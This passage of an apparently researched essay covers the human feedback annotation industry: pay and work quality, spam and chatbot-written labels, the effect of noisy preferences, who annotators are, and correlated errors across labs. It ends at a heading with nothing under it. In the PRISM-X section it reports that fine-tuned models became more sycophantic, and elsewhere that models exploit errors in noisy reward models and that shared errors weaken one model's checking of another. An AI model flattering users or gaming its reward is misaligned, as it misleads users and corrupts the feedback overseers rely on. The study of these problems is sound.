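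### Whether better pay produces better work

Low pay does not necessarily lead to poor work. In a 2009 study on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts found that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. They attributed this to anchoring, in which people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them. The payment scheme had more effect than the amount. Workers who had to meet a quota to get paid did better work for less money than workers paid per item.

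In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result with a task where taking care improves the work. They paid 1,000 workers a base of 50 cents each to proofread articles into which they had inserted 20 spelling errors. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75 percent of the errors that other workers found, while others got the extra dollar unconditionally. Both groups found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who had no bonus.

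An unconditional raise worked as well as a conditional one. Ho and colleagues explain this by the fear of rejection. A requester on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, and people apparently took more care when they had more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors.

Ho and colleagues think earlier studies found no effect from bonuses because the tasks were easy enough that workers did them well even for low pay, or because extra instructions had already shown workers what standard to meet. In further experiments on four tasks, bonuses helped only on those where people who spent more time did better work. Very small bonuses had little or no effect.

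Much human feedback probably improves with effort. An annotator who checks every claim in two long answers will catch errors that a hurried reader misses, and a rubric tested against several answers will have fewer gaps. But an extra hour won't enable a generalist to judge a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, so in specialist fields pay affects quality mostly by determining who takes the job.

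Economists describe the link between pay and care with efficiency-wage models. In a simple version from Caldwell and colleagues, careful work costs a worker effort worth c, the employer catches and dismisses a careless worker with probability P, and a dismissed worker can earn b elsewhere. Careful work is worthwhile only if

w ≥ b + c / P

Suppose b is $20 an hour and the extra effort is worth $4. A vendor that catches half of its careless annotators must pay at least $28 an hour to make care worthwhile, and one that catches a fifth must pay at least $40. Better checking can therefore substitute for higher pay.

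In this model, concentration could raise or lower the quality of feedback. A vendor with few rivals can pay less, but its annotators have fewer other places to work, which lowers b and gives them more to lose if they are dismissed. It might therefore get careful work at low pay from annotators who depend on it. Specialists with good options elsewhere have a high b, and at low pay they would either leave or stop taking care. Researchers have not tested this prediction on data vendors. The nearest evidence in the review comes from a large warehouse company, where a higher starting wage reduced departures and raised productivity.

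### Projects that end without notice

Annotators' income also depends on whether the work continues. The best-documented disruption is the end of Musen, a Mercor project on which thousands of contractors reviewed videos from Facebook and Instagram. Five of them told Forbes (2025) that managers had said in October to expect work until at least December, but that Mercor then paused the project at times and cut their hours. In November, Mercor canceled Musen and contractors lost access to Slack. Hours later, Mercor offered them work on a new project, Nova, at a lower rate. The company never officially named the customer, though workers were told it was Meta.

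The rate fell from $21 an hour to $16, according to Ngo, who cites Business Insider. The headline of Forbes's original article put the cut at a third, but these rates imply 24 percent. A contractor who moved to the new project, Nova, said the tasks were nearly identical. Mercor told contractors that Nova would provide more stable earnings. Its spokesperson called the claims inaccurate without giving details, and Foody said the job descriptions had described Musen as temporary.

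Mercor has not published how many people accepted the cut from $21 to $16. That number would be a useful clue to its bargaining power. If the elasticity of labor supply were 2, the cut would drive away about 42 percent of the workforce, compared with only 3 percent at the Mechanical Turk figure of 0.1. Even the true number would be hard to interpret, because Mercor had closed the old project and contractors who refused the new rate would have had no work from Mercor.

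No public evidence shows whether the judgments got worse after the cut. A sudden cancellation could lower quality even if pay stayed the same. Annotators improve as they learn a project's instructions, and a vendor that breaks up an experienced team loses that learning. People who expect a project to be cancelled also have a reason to rush through as many tasks as they can first.

Unclear performance targets may add to the pressure to hurry. In the Verge feature, excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza writes that decent earnings depend partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". An annotator who doesn't know how a vendor weighs speed against accuracy may well guess that speed counts for more. Fact-checking is then easy to skip, since nobody sees whether the annotator did it.

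### Spam and AI-written feedback

Some annotators submit work without really attempting the task. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that supplied training data to Google. Experts in relevant fields were supposed to do the work, but according to internal documents, contributors flooded the program with spam during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and explanations written by a GPT model.

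A former manager told Inc. that Scale did not verify degrees and once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers got paid anyway, and some of those whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location. Scale disputes the story and says it removed spam before data reached customers. The documents are good evidence that the program had a serious spam problem, but they do not establish how much of the spam reached Google. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (Casilli) argues more broadly that Scale marketed its expert programs as a premium product while low-paid workers did the work and people with credentials sat idle.

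Low pay does not seem to have been the main cause. A former contributor told Inc., "People made so much money." The efficiency-wage model suggests a better explanation. If a vendor hardly ever catches careless work, no realistic wage makes honest effort more profitable.

Text from a chatbot is harder to catch than gibberish. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a synthetic-text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. They caution that other tasks may be less suited to language models.

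More recent estimates are similar. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites an online survey in which 34 percent of participants admitted using a language model, and a study that attributed about 30 percent of open-ended crowdsourced answers to AI. In another study, up to 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text, which is an upper limit on AI use because people also paste for other reasons. Human raters are only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-written text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 of 100 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some.

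These figures come from surveys and writing tasks on crowdwork platforms, and may not apply to a vendor that interviews annotators and installs monitoring software on their computers. But pairwise comparisons could be even easier to fake, because an annotator can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and click that answer, leaving no text for anyone to examine.

Using AI does not always make an annotator's work worse. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that summaries written with a language model were of high quality but resembled one another. Labs also use AI feedback openly, and it costs them far less than human feedback. The harm comes when a lab cannot tell AI feedback from human feedback. Labs pay for human judgments to get information that their models lack, but an annotator who copies a chatbot's verdict supplies the chatbot's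 opinions and mistakes instead.

### What wrong labels do to training

How much random carelessness weakens preference data depends on the error rate. Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B 80 percent of the time, and carelessness reverses a share f of their choices at random. The share of recorded choices that favor A is then

(1 − f) × 0.8 + f × 0.2 = f + (1 − 2f) × 0.8

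At f = 0.2, the result is 0.68. This error rate would arise if 40 percent of judgments were random clicks, since half of those would match the careful choice by chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. At f = 0.5, the recorded choices contain no information about which answer is better.

A lab can compensate for careless judgments by buying more of them. If five annotators with an error rate of 0.2 judge the same pair independently and the lab adopts the majority view, A wins about 81 percent of the time. That is roughly as reliable as one careful judgment, but the lab has paid for five. This fails if the annotators share their errors, for instance because they use the same chatbot.

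Experiments suggest that training can magnify errors in feedback. Gao, Alon and Metzler added noise to preference data at different rates and measured the performance of models trained on it (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024). Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer was preferred, by 30 points. Filtering out low-confidence comparisons helped considerably, but only with certain types of noise.

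*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason for this sensitivity. The researchers used language models to simulate annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices. As reinforcement learning continued, the trained model got better and then worse, as it did with human feedback. The decline did not appear when one consistent simulated annotator made all the choices. A reward model trained on noisy data has more errors for the language model to exploit.

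These results are hard to apply to a particular vendor because vendors do not publish their error rates. Disagreement among annotators is a poor substitute, because some of it comes from differences in taste. Experimenters also usually add errors at random, while tired annotators probably make more errors on long and difficult answers, where a lab most needs human judgment.

### Whether large vendors check work better

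A large vendor can afford better defenses against bad work, which is the main argument that concentration might improve feedback. One common check is to mix in comparisons whose right answers the vendor already knows. Someone who clicks at random has a 2 percent chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 such questions right, while an annotator with 90 percent accuracy has a 99 percent chance. Experts must write these questions and replace them when annotators begin to recognize them. A set of questions costs about the same for 20 annotators as for 1,000, so large projects pay less per annotator.

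A large vendor also sees the same people on many projects, so it can give difficult work to those with good records and ban a cheater from all its projects at once. A ban is a stronger threat when there are few other vendors to work for, but a mistaken ban also does more harm to the annotator. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on documents that Business Insider found, reports that Scale kept lists marking workers as high quality, low quality or cheating, and that it had banned some people by mistake.

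Known-answer questions do little to stop annotators from using AI, since a chatbot may answer them correctly. Simple rules and obstacles help somewhat. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, about 30 percent of workers used a language model when the instructions did not mention such models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. A small vendor could take these steps as easily as a large one.

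The vendors' track records are only weak evidence that size improves quality. Scale was the market leader in 2023, when the reported spam problem in its Google program began, and it had more money for quality checks than most rivals. Surge overtook Scale with far fewer staff. Rapid growth may be a greater danger than small size, because a vendor that adds thousands of people in a few weeks has little time to check their credentials or read their work.

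A large annotator pool also does not guarantee that many people, or the right people, work on a given project. A former Mercor employee told Gazetteer SF that a 23-year-old manager had his father do most of a project for Anthropic that required PhD-level knowledge of computer science. The former employee also said the manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo. Mercor's spokesperson said the founders had not known about this practice. If the account is true, most of the judgments Anthropic received on that project came from one person, although it had paid for access to a network of experts.

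Vendors have more reason to spend money on checking their data when a lab that tests a dataset and finds poor work can easily take its next order elsewhere. Switching is easy for general comparisons, which many companies sell. It is harder for a rare specialty in which one vendor has recruited most of the available experts, because the lab may have to choose between accepting flawed feedback and training without it.

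## Who the annotators are and whose preferences models learn

Careful annotators can still disagree about which answer is better. Two honest physicians should usually agree about a drug dose, but they may disagree about how a chatbot should comfort a grieving user or whether it should take sides in a political dispute. When annotators disagree in this way, whom a vendor recruits can determine what a model learns.

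### How the mix of annotators changes a ranking

Suppose group 1 prefers answer X to answer Y 80 percent of the time, and group 2 prefers X only 30 percent of the time. If group 1 makes up 70 percent of the pool and everyone judges equally many pairs, the share of comparisons that X wins is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

If group 1 makes up only 30 percent of the pool, the share is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

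Under the Bradley–Terry model, X's score goes from 0.62 above Y's to 0.20 below it, so the reward model's ranking reverses. This happens when group 1's share falls below 40 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

Training can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 65 percent of judgments favor answer X and 35 percent favor answer Y. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so a language model trained heavily to maximize that score will mostly produce X. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes how majority views get amplified in this way. Majority voting adds to the effect, because if the lab collects five judgments per pair and keeps only the majority view, X wins 76 percent of the time instead of 65.

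Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models so that the share of models that score X higher matches the share of annotators who prefer X. They prove that a small set of models can come close to this match. Such a set would preserve the split between 65 and 35 percent, but it would also reproduce any skew in the annotator pool.

To correct a skewed pool, a lab has to know who gave each judgment. Suppose its users are split equally between the two groups, so that 55 percent of their judgments would favor X, but group 1 makes up only 30 percent of its annotators. Weighting each comparison from group 1 by 1.67 and each one from group 2 by 0.71 would raise X's share from 45 to 55 percent. The lab cannot do this if the vendor does not pass on the information or if a group is missing from the pool. Demographic groups also predict opinion only roughly. Halpern and colleagues note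 that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### How labs and vendors select annotators

Developers can select annotators heavily before annotation begins, as OpenAI did with its screening test for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues checked how often applicants agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, aiming for at least 75 percent agreement. They also scored applicants' replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt able to judge. For legal reasons, they could not hire by demographic criteria.

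Nineteen of the roughly 40 annotators answered a voluntary demographic survey. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as white. The published nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Nearly 90 percent had a university degree, but none had a doctorate.

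An earlier OpenAI project used a different pool of annotators. Of the 21 surveyed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino. For its first large feedback project, Anthropic hired US workers through Mechanical Turk and later Upwork, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what labs have published about their training. About 68 percent of these workers were white. Anthropic favored people who wrote a lot, and it did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. Two labs training similar assistants at about the same time thus collected preferences from very different people, largely because they recruited in different places.

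Screening for agreement can change the makeup of an annotator pool even when most test questions are uncontroversial. Suppose the two groups from the example apply in equal numbers, and applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. On 16 of these, both groups match the researchers 85 percent of the time. On the other four, group 1 matches them 80 percent of the time and group 2 only 30 percent. Then 91 percent of group 1 and 59 percent of group 2 would pass, so group 1 would grow from half of the applicants to 61 percent of the pool.

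Vendors now put more weight on credentials, and pay varies accordingly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a Meta-led project, used a data labeling platform that paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The top rate is about three times the lowest, which gives labs a reason to reserve experts for tasks that need their knowledge. A lab that also asks experts about tone or politics gets the preferences of a highly educated group, who may see such matters differently from most users.

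### What labs disclose about annotators

Labs now publish less about their annotators than they did in 2022. Chalkidis examined documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Only the 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic gave a demographic breakdown. OpenAI gave no further information about hiring for GPT-4 or later models. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic acknowledges using outside platforms but doesn't describe the workers.

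The other labs disclosed even less. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions human-generated data from vendors. Google wrote in 2023 that it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it is unclear whether these included preference data. Chalkidis found nothing about how annotators were selected for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

A lab may know more about its annotators than it publishes, but some buyers do not have this information themselves. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset for checking factual claims, used 25 annotators hired through the vendor Appen. The paper reports their average age and gender, but Appen did not disclose their nationality or where they lived. A lab without those details could not reweight its data by country.

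### Whose opinions models express

Since labs rarely describe their annotators, researchers have tried to work backward from the models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score for each question was

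1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers on the scale, and W is the average number of steps by which the model's probabilities must shift to match the group's answers. If everyone in a group chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chose the next answer, "a fair amount", would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0.

OpenAI's base model davinci, which had no feedback training, was closer to Americans earning less than $30,000 a year (0.801) than to those earning at least $100,000 (0.777). text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was closer to the higher earners (0.708) than to the lower earners (0.692). The feedback-trained OpenAI models were also closest to liberal and well-educated people. None of the nine models represented people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers well.

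The fall in all the scores is larger than the difference between income groups. Text-davinci-003 often put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, while real groups were divided. It had moved toward the most common view among liberals and moderates and lost the variety of opinion within those groups. A skewed annotator pool could explain which groups the model came closest to, but the loss of variety would be expected from any training that rewards a single best answer.

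These results don't identify the annotators. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the model's profile resembles that of the annotators in the InstructGPT survey, but warn that the workers and data behind OpenAI's commercial systems are not public. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models. The questions also measured American opinion, but most of the surveyed InstructGPT annotators were not American. The researchers' instructions, the choice of prompts and the screening could each have produced the same profile.

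### The "delve" hypothesis

The InstructGPT survey gives little support to the popular explanation that chatbots often use words such as "delve" because labs hired annotators in African countries where these words are common in formal English. Only one respondent came from an African country, Zimbabwe. However, the survey is weak evidence, since half of the annotators did not answer it and OpenAI may have recruited elsewhere for later models.

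Annotators' vocabulary could enter a model directly through the example answers they write. In pairwise comparisons, however, models usually write the answers, so a word can spread only if a model already uses it and annotators favor the answers that contain it. Annotators might favor those answers for sounding more formal or thorough, regardless of the variety of English they speak.

Comparing a model before and after feedback training can show whether feedback made a word like "delve" more common, but not whether the annotators' dialect was the reason. A direct test would give annotators from different countries pairs of answers that differ only in that word. If Americans favored "delve" as often as Nigerians did, feedback could still explain why the model uses it more, but dialect would not. The dialect hypothesis is plausible, but the little that labs have published about their annotators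 does not support it.

### Feedback from broader pools

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gives feedback and how people differ. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Participants described their backgrounds and values. Each then held about six conversations with models drawn from a set of 21 and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good, because they wanted to see disagreement.

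The participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread widely across the scale. This suggests that the make-up of an annotator pool matters much less for some qualities than for others. Even this pool was skewed toward white, Western and educated people, and all the participants spoke English. Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the UK and the US.

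Meta later collected a larger set, Community Alignment, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares both datasets with the one Anthropic released from its 2022 project, using counts from Zhang and colleagues. The last row gives the average number of comparisons per annotator.

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
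| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |

The average annotator in Anthropic's data contributed almost 1 percent of all comparisons, so a few people's tastes could have had a noticeable effect. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a close result reflects a divided public or one person's choice.

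A broad pool of annotators helps little if the answers they choose from are all alike. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One answer was balanced, two expressed opposite values, and one was a Llama model's default. The values included secular versus traditional outlooks, and personal freedom versus economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions.

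The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, and a judge model classified the values in their answers. Nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. A set of four ordinary answers from one model contained a traditional one only about 15 percent of the time. If a user writes about a loss and every answer offers secular comfort, an annotator who would prefer a religious answer cannot express that preference.

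Zhang and colleagues tested whether this lack of choice affects training. They used prompts from PRISM and a judge model that always preferred one set of values. With ordinary answers, fine-tuned models expressed those values more strongly than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Instructing one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the rate to between 70 and 90 percent, and worked better than collecting ordinary answers from 21 different models. The perfectly consistent judge was a simplified stand-in for a demographic group, since real groups disagree internally. Still, the result shows that a lab can recruit diverse annotators and fail to capture their values because of the answers it gives them to choose from.

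*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on the pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned each participant's individual tastes. Participants preferred these two models to the other two, an off-the-shelf Llama model and a model given a written description of the user. Learning individual tastes added little beyond training on the pooled ratings.

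This result is encouraging for diverse pools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The off-the-shelf model had received no additional feedback, so extra ratings from a narrow group might have improved it too. The participants also judged a model trained partly on their own ratings. Fine-tuning made the models more verbose and more sycophantic (they flattered users or agreed with them too readily), and people seem to have rewarded this. To measure the effect of diversity, an experimenter would have to train models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups and have each group judge every model. One of the researchers works for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in human feedback.

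### Whether annotators have preferences to record

All of these methods assume that annotators have preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not record a preference at all. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot that was influenced by the wording. Annotators may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, so that each applies a consistent standard but the standards differ.

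The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of the pairs, or 20 percent. The researchers classified 44 of these 136 in which the prompt, model and reply were exactly the same, and judged 25 to be responses without any real preference and 14 to be opinions formed on the spot. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

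In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

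This is good evidence that inconsistency can change what a dataset appears to show, but the cause of the inconsistency is less clear. Inattention may explain some of it, although the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The link between consistency and strictness could also be partly an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators might then remove people with a more permissive view as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models.

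Their argument changes how to read the example of two groups. Group 2 chose X 30 percent of the time, which looks like a moderate preference for Y, but the same figure would result if 40 percent of its members firmly preferred Y and the other 60 percent, having no preference, chose at random. A lab could tell these cases apart by asking the same people again, but not by collecting more comparisons from new people. Demographic quotas wouldn't solve the problem either, since age, ideology and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

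### When representation matters

Whether an annotator pool should represent the public depends on what the lab wants from it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. The lab should choose people who can reproduce its judgments and may overrule them when they fail to. Coyne places InstructGPT here because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In this role, it makes sense to screen annotators for agreement with the designers, and anyone who demands a representative pool misunderstands the task. Coyne considers extension suitable for questions such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since a company may decide the style of its product.

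When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, they tell the lab something it doesn't know. To check whether a medication dose is correct, the lab needs people with medical knowledge, and demographic balance matters little. If it wants to know how an answer might harm different people, it needs a diverse pool, because those at risk may notice harms that others miss. If it wants to know what a community finds offensive, the simplest method is to ask a representative sample. Agreement between annotators is a useful check on factual answers, but discarding unusual answers would distort a measurement of public opinion.

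In the authority role, annotators help decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and suggests this role for questions such as whether a chatbot should discuss who won a disputed election. The group must be a random or representative sample, and the lab must accept its decisions even when it disagrees. This role can't be combined with extension, because a lab that selects people for agreeing with it has not given them independent authority.

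Commercial annotation probably never meets the conditions for authority. Katya, the annotator in the Verge story, did not know whose model she was training or why, so she could hardly have represented anyone. The lab also writes the prompts and decides how to combine the annotators' judgments. Coyne warns that a company could point to its annotators to shift responsibility for decisions it still controls. Someone who thinks companies should remain fully responsible for their products might therefore prefer extension, even though it leaves more decisions to a few designers.

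Labs often mix these roles in a single task. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions asked annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm to use. One annotator might have applied OpenAI's policy, another a personal view and a third the standards of a community. Some of the resulting disagreement would come from the instructions, so recruiting different annotators would not remove it. Coyne recommends assessing each quality in a separate process with its own annotators and checks. This would cost more, but a lab could then pay experts to assess answers about medication and a representative sample to assess offensiveness, without relying on either group to judge everything.

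### Narrow pools and few vendors

A narrow pool of annotators and a small number of vendors are separate problems. PRISM and Community Alignment each recruited through a single platform, yet both reached several countries: PRISM's participants were born in 75, and Community Alignment's annotators were in five. InstructGPT used two suppliers and got a small group of annotators who were mostly young and university-educated. In these cases, the buyer's requirements and budget seem to have mattered more than the number of suppliers. Ten vendors may also hire the same people if they all advertise for English-speaking professionals on the same job sites.

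The effect of adding vendors depends on how their pools differ. In the earlier example, the lab's users come equally from both groups, so X should win 55 percent of comparisons. Suppose group 1 makes up 50 percent of the average vendor's pool, but this figure varies independently across vendors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the lab buys from one vendor, X's share of wins will typically miss 55 percent by about 10 points. Splitting the order equally among four vendors reduces the typical error to about 5 points.

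If group 1 instead makes up 80 percent of every vendor's pool, X wins 70 percent of comparisons whether the lab buys from one vendor or ten. Buying from more vendors averages out biases specific to each one but cannot correct a bias they all share. To correct a shared bias, the lab has to recruit more people from the underrepresented groups or, if the pool already includes some, give their judgments more weight.

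Concentration can still make a narrow annotator pool harder to broaden. A lab with many possible suppliers can switch to one that recruits in the missing countries or reports who its annotators are, while a lab that depends on one vendor has less power to insist on either. A large vendor's decisions also affect several labs at once. If it stopped recruiting in India, for example, every lab that relied on it for Hindi annotation would lose part of its pool, and without demographic reports the labs might not notice.

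## Whether shared annotators give different models the same errors

Buying more judgments from one vendor averages out the quirks of individual annotators, but not the biases they share. If several labs use that vendor, their models may all learn those biases.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose annotators score how much better one answer is than another. Each score is the sum of the correct value, the vendor effect and the annotator's own deviation. Let s_v² be the variance of the effects across vendors and s_a² the variance of the individual deviations. If a lab hires n annotators from each of V vendors and these errors are independent, the variance of the average score is

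s_v²/V + s_a²/(Vn)

Hiring more people from the same vendors shrinks only the second term. With s_v² = 0.04 and s_a² = 1, 1,000 annotators from one vendor give 0.040 + 0.001 = 0.041, and a million would still give slightly more than 0.040. Splitting the 1,000 equally among four vendors gives 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011, which cuts the typical error from about 0.20 to 0.10. Although the vendor effect accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance of a single score in this example, 1,000 annotators from one vendor give the lab only about as much information as 25 annotators from 25 different vendors.

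*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) compared 298 medical image annotators from five companies with 518 workers on Mechanical Turk. The company annotators were about a tenth as likely to make severe errors. Adding pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34 percent at the companies and 14 percent on Mechanical Turk, so the same instructions can have different effects at different suppliers. However, the study measured accuracy in labeling images, not preferences between answers.

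*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such leanings are likely because a vendor's annotators often share a region, tools, policies and schedules. For example, labeling unsafe material may affect how annotators later rank ordinary answers. The paper proposes an audit to look for traces of this effect in preference data, but does not estimate s_v².

### From one lab to several

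Suppose two labs each hire 1,000 annotators, and nobody works for both. The correlation between the errors in their feedback is the shared variance divided by the total variance.

| How the labs buy | Variance of each lab's error | Correlation between the labs' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same vendor | 0.041 | 0.98 |
| Each uses a different vendor | 0.041 | 0 |
| Each uses two vendors, with one in common | 0.021 | 0.48 |
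| Both use the same four vendors | 0.011 | 0.91 |

If both labs buy from the same four vendors, their errors become smaller but remain almost as strongly correlated. A lab that cares only about its own model has no reason to avoid its rivals' suppliers, because sharing them does not change its own error. Hostile annotations from a shared vendor could also reach several labs.

The correlation matters because labs use models to grade, filter and monitor the output of other models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

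p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time, so the second model catches 90 percent of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7 percent, and the second model catches only 63 percent of the first model's errors.

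Adding checkers helps less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### The monoculture argument

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

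For example, suppose there are three applicants and only the best one is worth hiring. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that person first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, one of them hires the best applicant 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent when both use their own evaluators. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the applicant the algorithm ranked second, while an independent ranking would give it another chance to find the best applicant if the first firm missed them.

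Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking.

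The theorem applies to human feedback only by analogy. Each lab may reasonably choose the vendor with the best annotators, and the labs' models may then be worse at catching one another's mistakes. But labs do not compete for a single correct answer the way firms compete for an applicant, so the theorem cannot show how large the loss would be. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

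*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines harm to particular people that averages can hide. It divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, all three would be expected to fail one person in a thousand. If all three actually fail one person in a hundred, the ratio is 10.

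To test whether shared data raises this ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models on credit and US census records, giving the models in each group either the same people's records or separate samples from the same population. Models trained on the same records were no less accurate, but they generally failed the same individuals more often. The reverse sometimes happened. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, image models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared pretrained one.

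*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that every decision-maker will exclude the same people. In simulations by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the effect depended on the setting. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable for every job, but if the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have been left out. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got positions they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants received several offers and could choose.

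### How similar the models' errors are

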